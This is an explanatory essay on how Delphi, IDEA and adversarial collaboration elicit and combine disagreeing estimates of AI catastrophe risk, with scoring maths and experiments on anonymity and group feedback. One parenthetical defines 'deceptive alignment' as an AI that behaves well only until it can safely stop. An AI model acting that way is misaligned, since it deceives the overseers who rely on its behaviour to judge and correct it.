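# Delphi, IDEA and adversarial collaboration: which structured protocols move disagreement about AI risk

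## The dispute over AI risk, the three protocols and how to score them

Delphi, IDEA and adversarial collaboration are procedures for working with people who disagree about a question that data cannot yet settle. Each one sets in advance who answers, in what order, how much of one another's reasoning the participants see, and what happens to their answers. Ecologists use Delphi and IDEA to estimate the state of reefs and fisheries, and health economists use them to judge treatments too new for long trials. Psychologists use adversarial collaboration to settle disputes between rival laboratories. Since 2022 researchers have tried these procedures, or parts of them, on whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. People who have studied that question for years give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

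### How far apart the estimates are

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, had 22 people with opposed views work together on the question of how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (roughly, human extinction or a collapse with no recovery). The initial median estimate was 25% among the eleven "concerned" participants and 0.10% among the eleven "skeptics", a 250-fold difference. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the two figures represent the extremes of the debate. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a larger contest the institute had run the year before, the experts' median for an AI catastrophe was only about six times that of the generalist forecasters.

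The gap was still there in 2026. That September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compared two estimates. One was a 25% probability of human extinction within the next few decades, attributed to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The other came from experts on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP, a repeated survey begun in 2025), who gave an AI-caused catastrophe a 2% probability by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

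These two numbers describe different events. The panel answered a question about the death of at least a tenth of humanity, which is a much broader category than extinction. If the 25% was about extinction, the same person must give the broader category at least 25%, so matching the wording could only widen the gap. But the 25% may have meant something else. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports Amodei's estimate as 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome", and points out that some people who talk of doom mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

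The size of the harm matters at least as much. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025, who on average gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities alone. The LEAP experts gave an AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030. A single person could hold both views without contradiction, because the two surveys defined catastrophe differently. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms, while LEAP counted only events with more than 800 million deaths.

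In the 2023 project, every concerned participant was a domain expert, chosen for knowledge of the subject, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters. A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that one way to join that pool is to give a run of highly accurate answers on Good Judgment Open, a continuing online contest about geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the two groups in the XPT as having distinct claims to knowledge about the future. That is fair, since the experts know AI and the superforecasters have been right before, though mostly about elections and wars and over months or a few years.

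Expertise does not reliably predict how concerned someone is, though. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, so a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up. The paper itself studied the audience at a Harvard event, whose mean estimate was 50.5% before anyone had spoken. People who attend an event on AI extinction are self-selected, as are people who agree to join an expert panel.

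Superforecasters also think AI is likely to cause serious harm. In the survey wave behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, reversing the usual order of the two groups at this low threshold. Much of the dispute is about whether harm would grow from this scale to the death of a tenth of humanity. Some is about the speed of AI progress. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

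Some individuals' estimates are more extreme than any panel's median. Scribner lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, as putting the chance of doom at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, as considering it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust." In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, put the chance that "we all die" at about 50% (Irving 2026, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

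Some critics think that putting a probability on extinction from AI is meaningless. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such a probability "a hunch with a percent sign" because AI has never caused an extinction, whereas weather forecasts rest on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of flights. She argues that combining experts' baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. The pioneering AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such estimates is making a wild guess. No protocol can supply the missing record, but one might get people to answer the same question, show them evidence they had not seen, and combine their judgments by a rule that does not favour the loudest. Whether that is worth much depends on how each protocol works.

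### What happens in each protocol

Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and their colleagues developed Delphi in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute. Each panellist answers alone. The organiser then sends everyone a summary of how their answers compare with the group's, and each panellist may revise, again alone. The cycle repeats, and the panellists have no other contact. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a guide for health economists by Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), notes that organisers expect the answers to settle on a consensus after several rounds, but that there is no agreed definition of consensus. Studies have used thresholds from 51% to 80% agreement.

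Versions of Delphi differ a good deal. The European Food Safety Authority's version stops after a set number of rounds and averages the answers instead of seeking consensus. Soares and colleagues describe a small application in which three melanoma specialists estimated how often a type of advanced cancer spreads to particular sites. The specialists answered once, read one another's anonymous estimates and reasons, and answered again. The researchers then averaged the second set of estimates.

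Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi in which experts could see their peers' ratings and written reasons in every round. They use Delphi both to bring genuine disagreement to the surface and to remove artificial disagreement, which arises when two people have read a definition differently. Removing artificial disagreement should narrow the spread of answers, but surfacing genuine disagreement need not, so the spread alone is a poor measure of whether a Delphi has worked.

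IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Mark Burgman and colleagues at the University of Melbourne developed it in the 2010s. It takes its rounds from Delphi and, from Cooke's classical method, the option of giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) used IDEA to ask about 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. One was the number of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, that surveyors would count per two-minute tow at Rib Reef.

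1. *Investigate.* Participants had two weeks to look into the questions and reply privately. For each question they gave a lower bound, an upper bound, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the bounds. Seventy-six people did so.
2. *Discuss.* The researchers divided them at random into eight groups. Each group received a graph of its members' estimates without names, together with the comments people had written. For ten days participants sent remarks to a facilitator, who circulated them daily and asked those at the low and high ends to explain themselves.
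3. *Estimate.* Everyone could then answer again, privately. Fifty-eight people stayed for this round, and 45 of them changed at least one number.
4. *Aggregate.* The researchers averaged the final estimates in each group, with equal weights.

The discussion of the starfish question shows the kinds of error the second step can catch. One participant had written 60 and, on rereading, corrected it to 0.6. Another had thought Rib Reef was closer to Innisfail than to Townsville, and lowered their estimate to 4 after looking again. The surveyors' count was 0.14. Both participants changed their answers without being persuaded of a new theory about starfish. Two of the 14 questions also had ambiguous wording that seems to have scattered the first answers, so the facilitator rewrote them before the second round. A question about AI "doom" is even more ambiguous.

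The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named adversarial collaboration and championed it in the early 2000s as a replacement for the exchange of critiques and rejoinders in journals. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, define it as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. The opponents state where they disagree, design an experiment whose result both sides agree in advance will bear on the dispute, run it, and publish together.

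No experiment can settle what will happen by 2100, so the two sides in an adversarial collaboration on AI risk look instead for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the larger risk. They prefer questions that will be resolved soon. Each side says how much a given answer would change its estimate, and at the end everyone estimates the larger risk again.

| | Delphi | IDEA | Adversarial collaboration |
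|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | Private | Private | Positions are open from the start |
| What participants see | A summary of the group's answers, sometimes with reasons | Each estimate in their group, without names, plus comments | The opponents' full case |
| Contact | None, except through the organiser | Discussion under a facilitator | Direct and often long |
| Final estimate | Private | Private | Varies by project |
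| Agreement sought | On the answer, in the classic form | On what the question means | On the test, and on what its results would mean |
| What comes out | A consensus, or an average after a set number of rounds | An average of the second estimates | A test or a list of cruxes, and each side's view before and after |

The European Food Safety Authority's version of Delphi is similar to IDEA. Both collect private estimates before and after a discussion and average the final ones, but they run the discussion differently. The row on agreement matters more for a dispute like the one over AI. Soares and colleagues warn that a procedure that aims at consensus can produce an artificially narrow range, because people who still disagree have stopped showing it. Averaging private estimates lets them keep disagreeing, so the combined distribution is wider.

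### Accuracy, calibration and informativeness

Accuracy is the closeness of an estimate to what turned out to be true. For a yes-or-no event the usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If a forecaster gives probability $p$, and $o$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is

$$B = (p - o)^2,$$

averaged over all the questions. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The score rewards honesty: for a person who really believes the probability is $q$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest when $p = q$. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

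The Brier score is weak at distinguishing between small probabilities, which is where the AI dispute is strongest. Suppose the true chance of some kind of event is 0.1%, and a forecaster says 1%. The expected penalty for being ten times too high is only $(0.01 - 0.001)^2$, or 0.000081. Even a hundred separate questions of this kind, all passing without an event, would hardly help distinguish the two figures, and AI catastrophe is a single question. That result would occur about 90% of the time if the true chance were 0.1%, and still 37% of the time if it were 1%.

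For quantities such as starfish counts, Hemming and colleagues use a different measure. They first rescale every best guess, and the true value, so that the lowest guess from any participant becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With $b_n$ as the rescaled guess and $x_n$ as the rescaled truth on question $n$, the error over $N$ questions is

$$\text{ALRE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\log_{10}\frac{x_n+1}{b_n+1}\right|.$$

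ALRE is short for average log-ratio error, and again lower is better. The rescaling keeps questions with large numbers from dominating the score, but it also means that overestimates are penalized more than underestimates. Hemming and colleagues say that the logarithm treats a guess ten times too high the same as one ten times too low, which is true only of a plain ratio. If guesses on the starfish question ran from 0 to 60 and the truth was 0.14, a guess of 1.4 would score about 0.0090 and a guess of 0.014 about 0.0009, so the overestimate is penalized about ten times as heavily. A single mistaken guess of 60 would also shrink everyone's error on that question to almost nothing. Reported gains on this measure are still real, but their size is hard to interpret.

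Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. For intervals, it is the percentage that contain the truth, so a well-calibrated person's 80% intervals should contain it on eight questions out of ten. Participants in IDEA choose their own level of confidence because an earlier experiment found that this reduces overconfidence. The researchers then stretch or shrink every interval to a common 80%. For example, someone whose best guess is 10, with bounds of 6 and 20 and 60% confidence, ends up with bounds of about 4.7 and 23.3, because the distance from the best guess to each bound is multiplied by 80/60. Participants see the adjusted bounds and can change them in the second round.

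A person can score well on calibration just by giving very wide intervals, since one from zero to a billion starfish will always contain the true value. The informativeness score penalizes this. It is the width of a person's interval divided by the whole range that participants gave for the question, averaged over questions. Zero means no uncertainty and 1 means an interval as wide as the whole range, so a lower score is again better, provided the person is still well calibrated. Hemming and colleagues add that nobody has checked whether their scores are proper in the sense above. They tell participants that all three measures count, which should discourage anyone from gaming one of them.

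### Convergence and the error of the average

Convergence is a fall in the distance between estimates, wherever the truth lies. Its relation to accuracy follows from a short piece of algebra. Let $T$ be the truth, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the estimates and $m$ their average. Each person's error splits in two:

$$x_i - T = (x_i - m) + (m - T).$$

Square both sides and average over the panel. The cross term contains the average of $x_i - m$, which is zero, because deviations from an average cancel. Rearranging what remains gives

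$$(m-T)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-T)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-m)^2.$$

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the estimates. Scott Page, an American social scientist, calls this the diversity prediction theorem. If two panels have the same average squared error, the panel whose members disagree more has the more accurate average, because more of its members' errors cancel out.

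Take three people who estimate a quantity whose true value is 10.

| Estimates | Average | Squared error of the average | Average squared error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8, 20 (first round) | 10 | 0 | 56 | 56 |
| 6, 8, 10 (they gather round the middle member) | 8 | 4 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 16, 18, 20 (they gather round the highest) | 18 | 64 | 66.7 | 2.7 |

In the second row, two people have become much more accurate and nobody has become less accurate, but the panel's average has got worse because their errors no longer cancel out. In the third row, the variance is just as low and the average is far off. Anyone who looked only at the variance would rate these two panels as equally successful.

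Suppose that everyone on a panel moves the same fraction of the way towards the group's average estimate. The average stays where it was, so the panel has learned nothing. Yet the average squared error of the individuals falls, by exactly the reduction in the variance of their estimates. A study that reports better individual estimates after a second round may therefore have found only that people moved towards the average. It shows that the panel gained information only if the average itself improved.

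The identity also holds for Brier scores, with $T$ equal to 1 or 0, and it addresses part of Shendruk's complaint about combining hunches. The squared error of an average forecast is never greater than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, whether people base them on a century of flight records or on no data at all. But if the typical hunch is wildly wrong, the average may be only somewhat less wrong, and if everyone errs in the same direction, little of the error cancels out.

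### Percentage points or log-odds

The choice of scale can change the finding when measuring convergence between camps. The 2023 collaboration, later written up in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), is an example. From start to end, the concerned camp's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The gap fell from 24.90 to 19.88 percentage points, or by about 20%. The other natural scale is log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, on which 0.1% and 1% are far apart.

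| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, log-odds | −1.10 | −1.39 | −0.29 |
| Skeptics, log-odds | −6.91 | −6.72 | +0.18 |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | −8% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.90 | 19.88 | −20% |

The scale also affects how much each camp seems to have moved. The concerned camp accounts for almost all of the movement in percentage points (5.00 of 5.02), but the skeptics account for nearly two-fifths of it in log-odds.

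Which scale is better depends on the purpose. For a government that would spend on safety in proportion to the probability of disaster, percentage points matter, and the difference between 0.10% and 0.12% is close to nothing. Log-odds measure evidence. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence that is $k$ times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one adds $\log k$ to a person's log-odds, whatever they believed before. At the end of the project, the two medians were still a factor of 208 apart in odds, so a skeptic at the median would need evidence with $k = 208$ to reach the concerned camp's 20%.

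When a protocol shows both sides the same facts, the percentage-point gap between their forecasts can change even if neither side has moved towards the other's view. Suppose both see an alarming result and agree that it is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Someone at 25% goes to 50%, and someone at 0.10% goes to about 0.30%. The gap doubles in percentage points but stays the same in log-odds. If the result is instead reassuring by the same factor, 25% becomes 10% and 0.10% becomes about 0.03%. The percentage-point gap then falls by 60%, again with no change in log-odds, so a run of good news could look like persuasion. The log-odds converge only if one side learns something the other already knew, or if the two interpret the same evidence differently.

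### No outcome and no control group

None of these accuracy scores can be calculated until the true answer is known. The reef panel sent in its last estimates in early April 2016. The first measurement arrived on 12 May and the last in October. One question, about stranded turtles, never got a usable answer because the counting method had changed in the meantime. Most people who make forecasts about 2100 will die before those forecasts can be scored.

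Besides the delay, extinction would leave nobody to record that the concerned camp had the better forecast, and survival would be only weak evidence against that camp. Someone who put the risk at 25% gave survival a 75% chance, and someone who put it at 0.10% gave survival a 99.9% chance, so reaching 2101 would favour the second forecast by a ratio of only about four to three. The headline of Irving's essay, that the answers to AI's most important questions will come too late, also applies to scoring these forecasts. Researchers instead use questions that resolve sooner, and have to assume that people who forecast those well are also good at forecasting 2100. The superforecasters' record on several years of geopolitics is real evidence of skill, but forecasting the end of the century is a very different task.

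Convergence, unlike accuracy, can be measured straight away, but its cause is hard to identify. Opinions about AI can change without anyone trying to persuade people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, over about nine months of ordinary survey waves, the share of LEAP experts who thought AI would most likely prove the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Had those experts spent the same months in a Delphi or an adversarial collaboration, its organisers could easily have attributed the change to the protocol.

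A control group would solve this problem. Organisers would randomly assign half the people to the protocol, have the other half simply answer twice, and subtract the second group's change from the first's. The 2023 collaboration had no control group. Its concerned members lowered their estimates by five points during a spring full of AI news, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, so the protocol may have caused all of that change or none of it. Evidence about what each part of a protocol does comes mostly from other subjects, where the answers arrive within months and organisers can assign people to groups at random.

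## Anonymity: hiding who said what

Delphi and IDEA hide which panellist gave which estimate, whereas the two sides in an adversarial collaboration know whom they are arguing with. Someone who reads "15%, from a famous professor" or "15%, from a person in the other camp" has a reason to accept or dismiss the figure before looking at any argument for it. Without the name, the reader has to judge the figure by the reasons that come with it. Hiding names should help if status is a poor guide to accuracy, and if group labels stop people learning from the other side. Researchers have tested both claims.

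A panellist can be anonymous to the other panellists, to the organisers or to the public. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* recommends that researchers state which they mean, because practice varies. *Protocol for developing an evidence-based expert consensus on efficacy evaluation* describes a Delphi on tic disorders in children in which the steering committee can identify each panellist's answers but the other panellists cannot. The organisers plan to publish the list of members without their answers. In *Expert Consensus Develops Multidisciplinary Pathway for Cancer Pain Management in Italy*, the steering committee received only aggregate data. This hides each person's answers from the organisers too, but it also prevents them from matching a person's second estimate to the first or scoring anyone's accuracy. Hemming and colleagues avoided this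 problem in their Great Barrier Reef study by having each participant choose a code name.

### Status as a guide to accuracy

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether experts' status predicts their performance. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, each with 13 to 25 people, for a total of 123 experts from fields such as epidemiology, veterinary science, ecology and biosecurity. The experts briefly described their training and experience to one another. Each then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they and each of the others would do on test questions. The study measured a person's status as the average rating from their peers. The experts then answered five to ten factual questions in private, discussed the answers, and answered again.

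Participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Peer ratings correlated with years of experience at between 0.49 and 0.84, and with people's ratings of themselves at between 0.68 and 0.94, even in workshops where strangers had only a one-minute introduction to judge by. But the ratings predicted accuracy poorly. The correlation between status and error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, with negative figures meaning that better-regarded experts were more accurate. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

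The respected experts were probably still a little more accurate than the rest, but by much less than their colleagues expected. Nine of the twelve correlations were negative, meaning that higher esteem went with better accuracy, though in groups this small a correlation has to reach roughly 0.4 to 0.55 to be significant. Pooling the six workshops, weighted by size, gives a correlation of about −0.19 before discussion and −0.18 after it, so peer esteem would account for 3% or 4% of the variation in accuracy. A group's average after discussion generally did as well as its best-regarded member or better.

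The reef study also supports this. Neither years of experience, self-rating nor affiliation predicted accuracy, and peers had not recommended the most accurate participants. When asked to name experts, participants named 85 men and 37 women. But the women who took part were slightly more accurate than the men, and their 80% intervals contained the truth 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the men's. Hemming and colleagues compared many characteristics, so the gender difference may be partly due to chance.

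Neither study compared people who knew each other's status with people who didn't. Participants in the workshops had all met, and their accuracy still improved after discussion. The two studies therefore show that status is weak evidence of accuracy, but they don't show how much harm deference does.

### Liberals, conservatives and Arctic sea ice

Group labels are the bigger worry in a dispute between camps. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018), in *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, tested their effect with a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice. The long-run trend was downward, but the last point turned up, and many people, especially conservatives, took the upturn to mean that the ice was recovering.

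The researchers recruited 2,400 people, half liberal and half conservative, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person forecast the extent of the ice in 2025 and had two chances to revise. People in the control groups worked alone. The others belonged to networks of 20 liberals and 20 conservatives, and saw the average answer of their four neighbours before each revision. One version of the network showed only that average, another added the logos of the two American parties at the bottom of the screen, and a third displayed the neighbours' political ideology.

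*Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?*, Sloane's account of the experiment for the university, reports that nearly 40% of the conservatives and 26% of the liberals got the direction of the trend wrong at the start. After an exchange without political cues, 88% of the conservatives and 86% of the liberals got it right, so the gap between them shrank from about 14 points to 2. Centola told Sloane that the improvements "vanished completely" when the party logos were on the screen.

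They persisted on at least one measure. The researchers also recorded how far each forecast was from 4.04 million square kilometres, a figure they took from NASA's projections. The table shows the average fall in that error from the first answer to the last, in millions of square kilometres.

| | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Network, no political cues | 0.57 | 0.26 |
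| Network, party logos | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Network, neighbours' ideology shown | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Conservatives improved just as much with the cues as without them. Only the condition without cues did significantly better than the conservative control group (p = 0.05, against 0.12 for each of the others), but error fell by similar amounts in all of them, so this is weak evidence that the cues did harm. Liberals improved most when they could see their neighbours' ideology, although their improvement without cues was low partly because error rose in one network.

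The comparison between versions is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers ran the three versions in separate periods over a year and, within each period, randomised people only between a network and a control group. In a smaller follow-up, they randomised the labels directly by showing 677 people four invented answers, either with or without a political ideology beside each one. Conservatives significantly corrected the direction of their forecasts without the labels (p = 0.02) but not with them (p = 0.21), while liberals improved either way. The experiment does not support the word "completely", though labels probably do some harm to the group with more to learn.

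Some of the gain may have come from participants moving towards their neighbours' average. About two-thirds had the direction right at the start, so that average probably tended to be on the correct side, and people who moved towards it could get the direction right without understanding the graph any better. In conservative-only networks, where fewer people started out right, 71% had the right direction by the end, compared with 88% of conservatives in mixed networks. If most of a group starts out wrong, the same exchange could spread the error.

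The experiment also used just one question, and Guilbeault, Becker and Centola could not identify any lasting effect on people's beliefs about climate change.

### Trials among experts

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) varied only anonymity, in a procedure much like the first three steps of IDEA. At a 2022 AI conference, three or four reviewers typically scored each paper, discussed it in a typed forum and could then revise their scores. The researchers randomly divided 701 papers and their reviewers into two conditions, and reviewers could see one another's names in only one of them. The meta-reviewers who oversaw the papers knew the names in both conditions.

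Final decisions were closer to the senior reviewers' scores when names were visible (p = 0.04), which is direct evidence that anonymity reduces deference among experts. Junior reviewers posted about as often either way (0.58 posts per paper without names, 0.57 with them), but senior reviewers posted more when anonymous (0.49 against 0.40). Politeness did not differ detectably.

A conference paper has no true score, so the trial cannot show whether the decisions got better. If senior reviewers are slightly better judges, as the pooled workshop figures weakly suggest, hiding their names discards a little information. Boudreau, in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, finds that experiments on peer review in general establish changes in behaviour more clearly than any improvement in judgement.

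Anonymity also doesn't stop people from knowing their own status. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues had medical school faculty score research proposals, then showed 247 of them invented scores from anonymous "other reviewers". The faculty changed their own scores 47% of the time, but the most highly cited did so 24% less than the rest, and women 13% more than men. Averaging the second-round estimates therefore gives extra weight to the people who changed theirs least, even though nobody on the panel knows who they are.

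Teplitskiy and colleagues also varied a group label, by telling reviewers that the others came from their own discipline or a different one. Reviewers showed no significant preference for their own discipline. This suggests that experts may be less swayed by group labels than the public is by party logos, but a medical discipline is a much weaker allegiance than a political party.

The evidence from Delphi itself is thinner. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2015), in *Three nested RCTs of dual or single stakeholder feedback within Delphi surveys*, randomised patients and health professionals who were rating items for sets of core outcomes in surgery. Some saw only their own group's ratings between rounds, while others saw both groups' ratings separately. The type of feedback made no difference to how often people changed a rating or by how much. No participants saw the two groups' ratings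 merged, so the trials do not show what would happen if the organisers removed the group labels.

### What anonymity costs

Nobody has to answer for an anonymous estimate. *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of online deliberation, warns that anonymity can lead to less reflection and more extreme contributions. The conference trial found no sign of rudeness, but its meta-reviewers always knew who was writing. Organisers can preserve some accountability by knowing the names but not sharing them. In forecasting, they can also score each person under a code name, which gives people a reason to be careful without exposing their reputation to the group. Scoring does little to discipline estimates for 2100, because the outcome won't be known for decades.

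A person who gets no credit for a good argument may also put less effort into writing one, but the evidence is mixed. *Online Deliberation Design* (2013) describes an experiment in which Korean voters participated more when they could post anonymously, although outside raters thought the discussion was more effective when it included identity cues. It also describes a company forum where staff wrote fewer and shorter posts after the company ended anonymous posting. Neither case measured the quality of reasoning on a hard forecasting question. For a panel of volunteers, the risk that some will say less under their own names looks at least as serious as the risk of lazy anonymous comments.

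Names can also carry useful information. i2Insights' *Generating evidence using the Delphi method* (2023) notes that panellists often want to know something about one another. Someone who has run the relevant experiment deserves more attention on that point than someone who has read about it. Organisers can partly solve this by asking panellists to state the basis for a claim ("I have worked on this kind of model") without giving their names, but this cannot replace trust between particular people. In the 2023 collaboration on AI risk, peers' changes of mind acted as a crux, and panellists cannot respond to such changes if they cannot see who made them.

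In a small field, panellists may easily guess the names anyway. *Remote Patient Education for People Living with an Ostomy*, an Italian Delphi study, acknowledges that panellists might recognise one another. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* adds that deference to authority may persist in an anonymous panel if people can see institutional affiliations. When panellists can guess the names, anonymity still has its drawbacks but brings them little benefit.

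### When the estimate reveals the camp

None of these experiments was about AI risk, so any effect there is an inference, though the inference about status is fairly safe. Burgman and colleagues note that experts learn to judge well where feedback is quick and clear, as in weather forecasting. Nobody has had such feedback on AI catastrophe, so there is little reason to expect eminence to be a better guide to accuracy there than it was on questions about frogs and weeds. Hiding eminent names should reduce deference, as it did at the conference, and probably loses little accuracy.

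Camps are much harder to hide. In the sea-ice experiment, an answer revealed very little about its author's politics. In a group with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, someone who forecast more ice would be a conservative about 60% of the time. If the AI-risk camps are as far apart as they were in the 2023 collaboration, a panellist who sees 25% beside a code name can easily tell which camp it came from.

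The written reasons also give clues to who wrote them. *Partisan styles of self-presentation in U.S. Twitter bios* found that liberal and conservative users still formed separate clusters after the researchers removed every explicitly partisan term from their profiles. In the experiment in *A political spectrograph*, adding a speaker's party to a political statement barely changed how people assessed its ideology, presumably because the words had already revealed it. Arguments about AI risk have their own vocabulary, and a paragraph about "deceptive alignment" (an AI that behaves well only until it can safely stop) suggests a different social circle from one about base rates. The camps also overlap with employers and funders, so guessing the camp can narrow down who the author is.

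Organisers might restore some of the anonymity by paraphrasing the arguments in neutral language, which loses detail, or by showing the reasons separately from the numbers, which loses the link between an argument and its conclusion. Nobody appears to have tested either measure on AI risk.

In disagreements about AI risk, anonymity towards the public may matter more than anonymity within the panel. An employee of an AI company who puts the risk at 20% has an obvious reason not to say so under their own name, and an advocate who has spent years warning of a 50% risk would find it awkward to be seen moving to 10%. Keeping estimates confidential removes both pressures. It also hides conflicts of interest from readers, unless the organisers publish how estimates differ by type of employer, in groups large enough that nobody can identify an individual.

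## Repeated rounds with group feedback: the Delphi record

Delphi panelists are anonymous to one another, but they see the group's answer between rounds. They may learn something from colleagues who know more, or they may feel uncomfortable disagreeing with the group. Either reaction narrows the spread of answers in the next round, so we can't tell from a narrower spread which one occurred. To distinguish them, we need questions with known answers or a close look at who changed their answers and who didn't.

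### What panellists see, and who moves

*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) explains that organisers can feed back individual estimates, summary statistics or a set of arguments. A panellist who sees only the median (the middle estimate) learns whether their own estimate is high or low, but not why. A histogram also shows whether the other estimates form one cluster or two. This matters when a panel is split into camps, because the median may then be a number that nobody believes. Written arguments give panellists reasons to revise their estimates that don't depend on how many others hold a view. OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out that the facilitator has to pass on all the important information because the experts never meet face to face.

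A little algebra shows when feedback helps. Suppose panellist $i$ starts at $x_i$ and then moves a fraction $w_i$ of the way to the group's average, $m$. The new average is

$$m' = m + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,(m - x_i) = m - \mathrm{Cov}(w, x),$$

where the last term is the covariance between how far people move and where they started. If willingness to move has nothing to do with position, the covariance is zero and the average stays where it was. If people with high estimates give more ground than people with low ones, the average falls, which is an improvement only if the truth was lower than the first average.

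Take four people who estimate a quantity whose true value is 10.

| | Estimates | Average | Error of the average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 8, 10, 12, 30 | 15 | 5 | 22 |
| Second round, if only the highest moves halfway | 8, 10, 12, 22.5 | 13.1 | 3.1 | 14.5 |
| Second round, if only the other three move halfway | 11.5, 12.5, 13.5, 30 | 16.9 | 6.9 | 18.5 |

The range shrinks in both versions of the second round. But in the last row, three well-informed people deferred to an average that one bad guess had inflated, which made the panel less accurate.

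Feeding back the median, which is 11 here, limits the effect of a single wild guess. On a panel with an odd number of members, if everyone moves part of the way towards the median, the median doesn't change, because nobody has crossed it. So if the median of such a panel shifts between rounds, at least one person has done something other than drift towards the group. They may have read a good argument or noticed a mistake of their own, but a fall in the spread isn't evidence of either, because drifting towards the median also reduces the spread.

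*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a Delphi improves accuracy when the less accurate members move towards the more accurate ones more than the reverse, and that written reasons should encourage this. The idea is plausible, since people who know the answer have more reason to keep it than people who were guessing, but it requires people to have some sense of how much they know. *Improving the Delphi process* (Bolger and Wright, 2011), a review of the social psychology, is less optimistic. It found that pressures towards consensus remain even in a Delphi, and that a panellist's confidence may signal status instead of expertise.

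### Testing for a pull towards the majority

An experiment in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested a simplified Delphi on multiple-choice questions with definite answers. Participants revised their answers repeatedly and saw only a summary of the group's choices. Although participants had an incentive to admit when they didn't know, the researchers found substantial social influence, which they call surprising.

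Bolger and colleagues went further and controlled the majority opinion that participants saw. Thirty people first answered ten yes-or-no forecasting questions, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory, and gave reasons. The researchers then recruited 252 others online, who answered the same questions with a reason and a level of confidence. Each of these participants next saw between 6 and 18 of the earlier answers, with reasons. Two-thirds of the answers shown always disagreed with the participant's own.

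Few participants changed their answers, and even the groups that changed most revised only a little over one in ten. People who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness changed their answers more often, but those who started out less confident did not. About as many changes were for the worse as for the better, and on one question the changes for the worse clearly outnumbered the improvements. Bolger and colleagues conclude that a procedure like Delphi doesn't automatically improve opinions.

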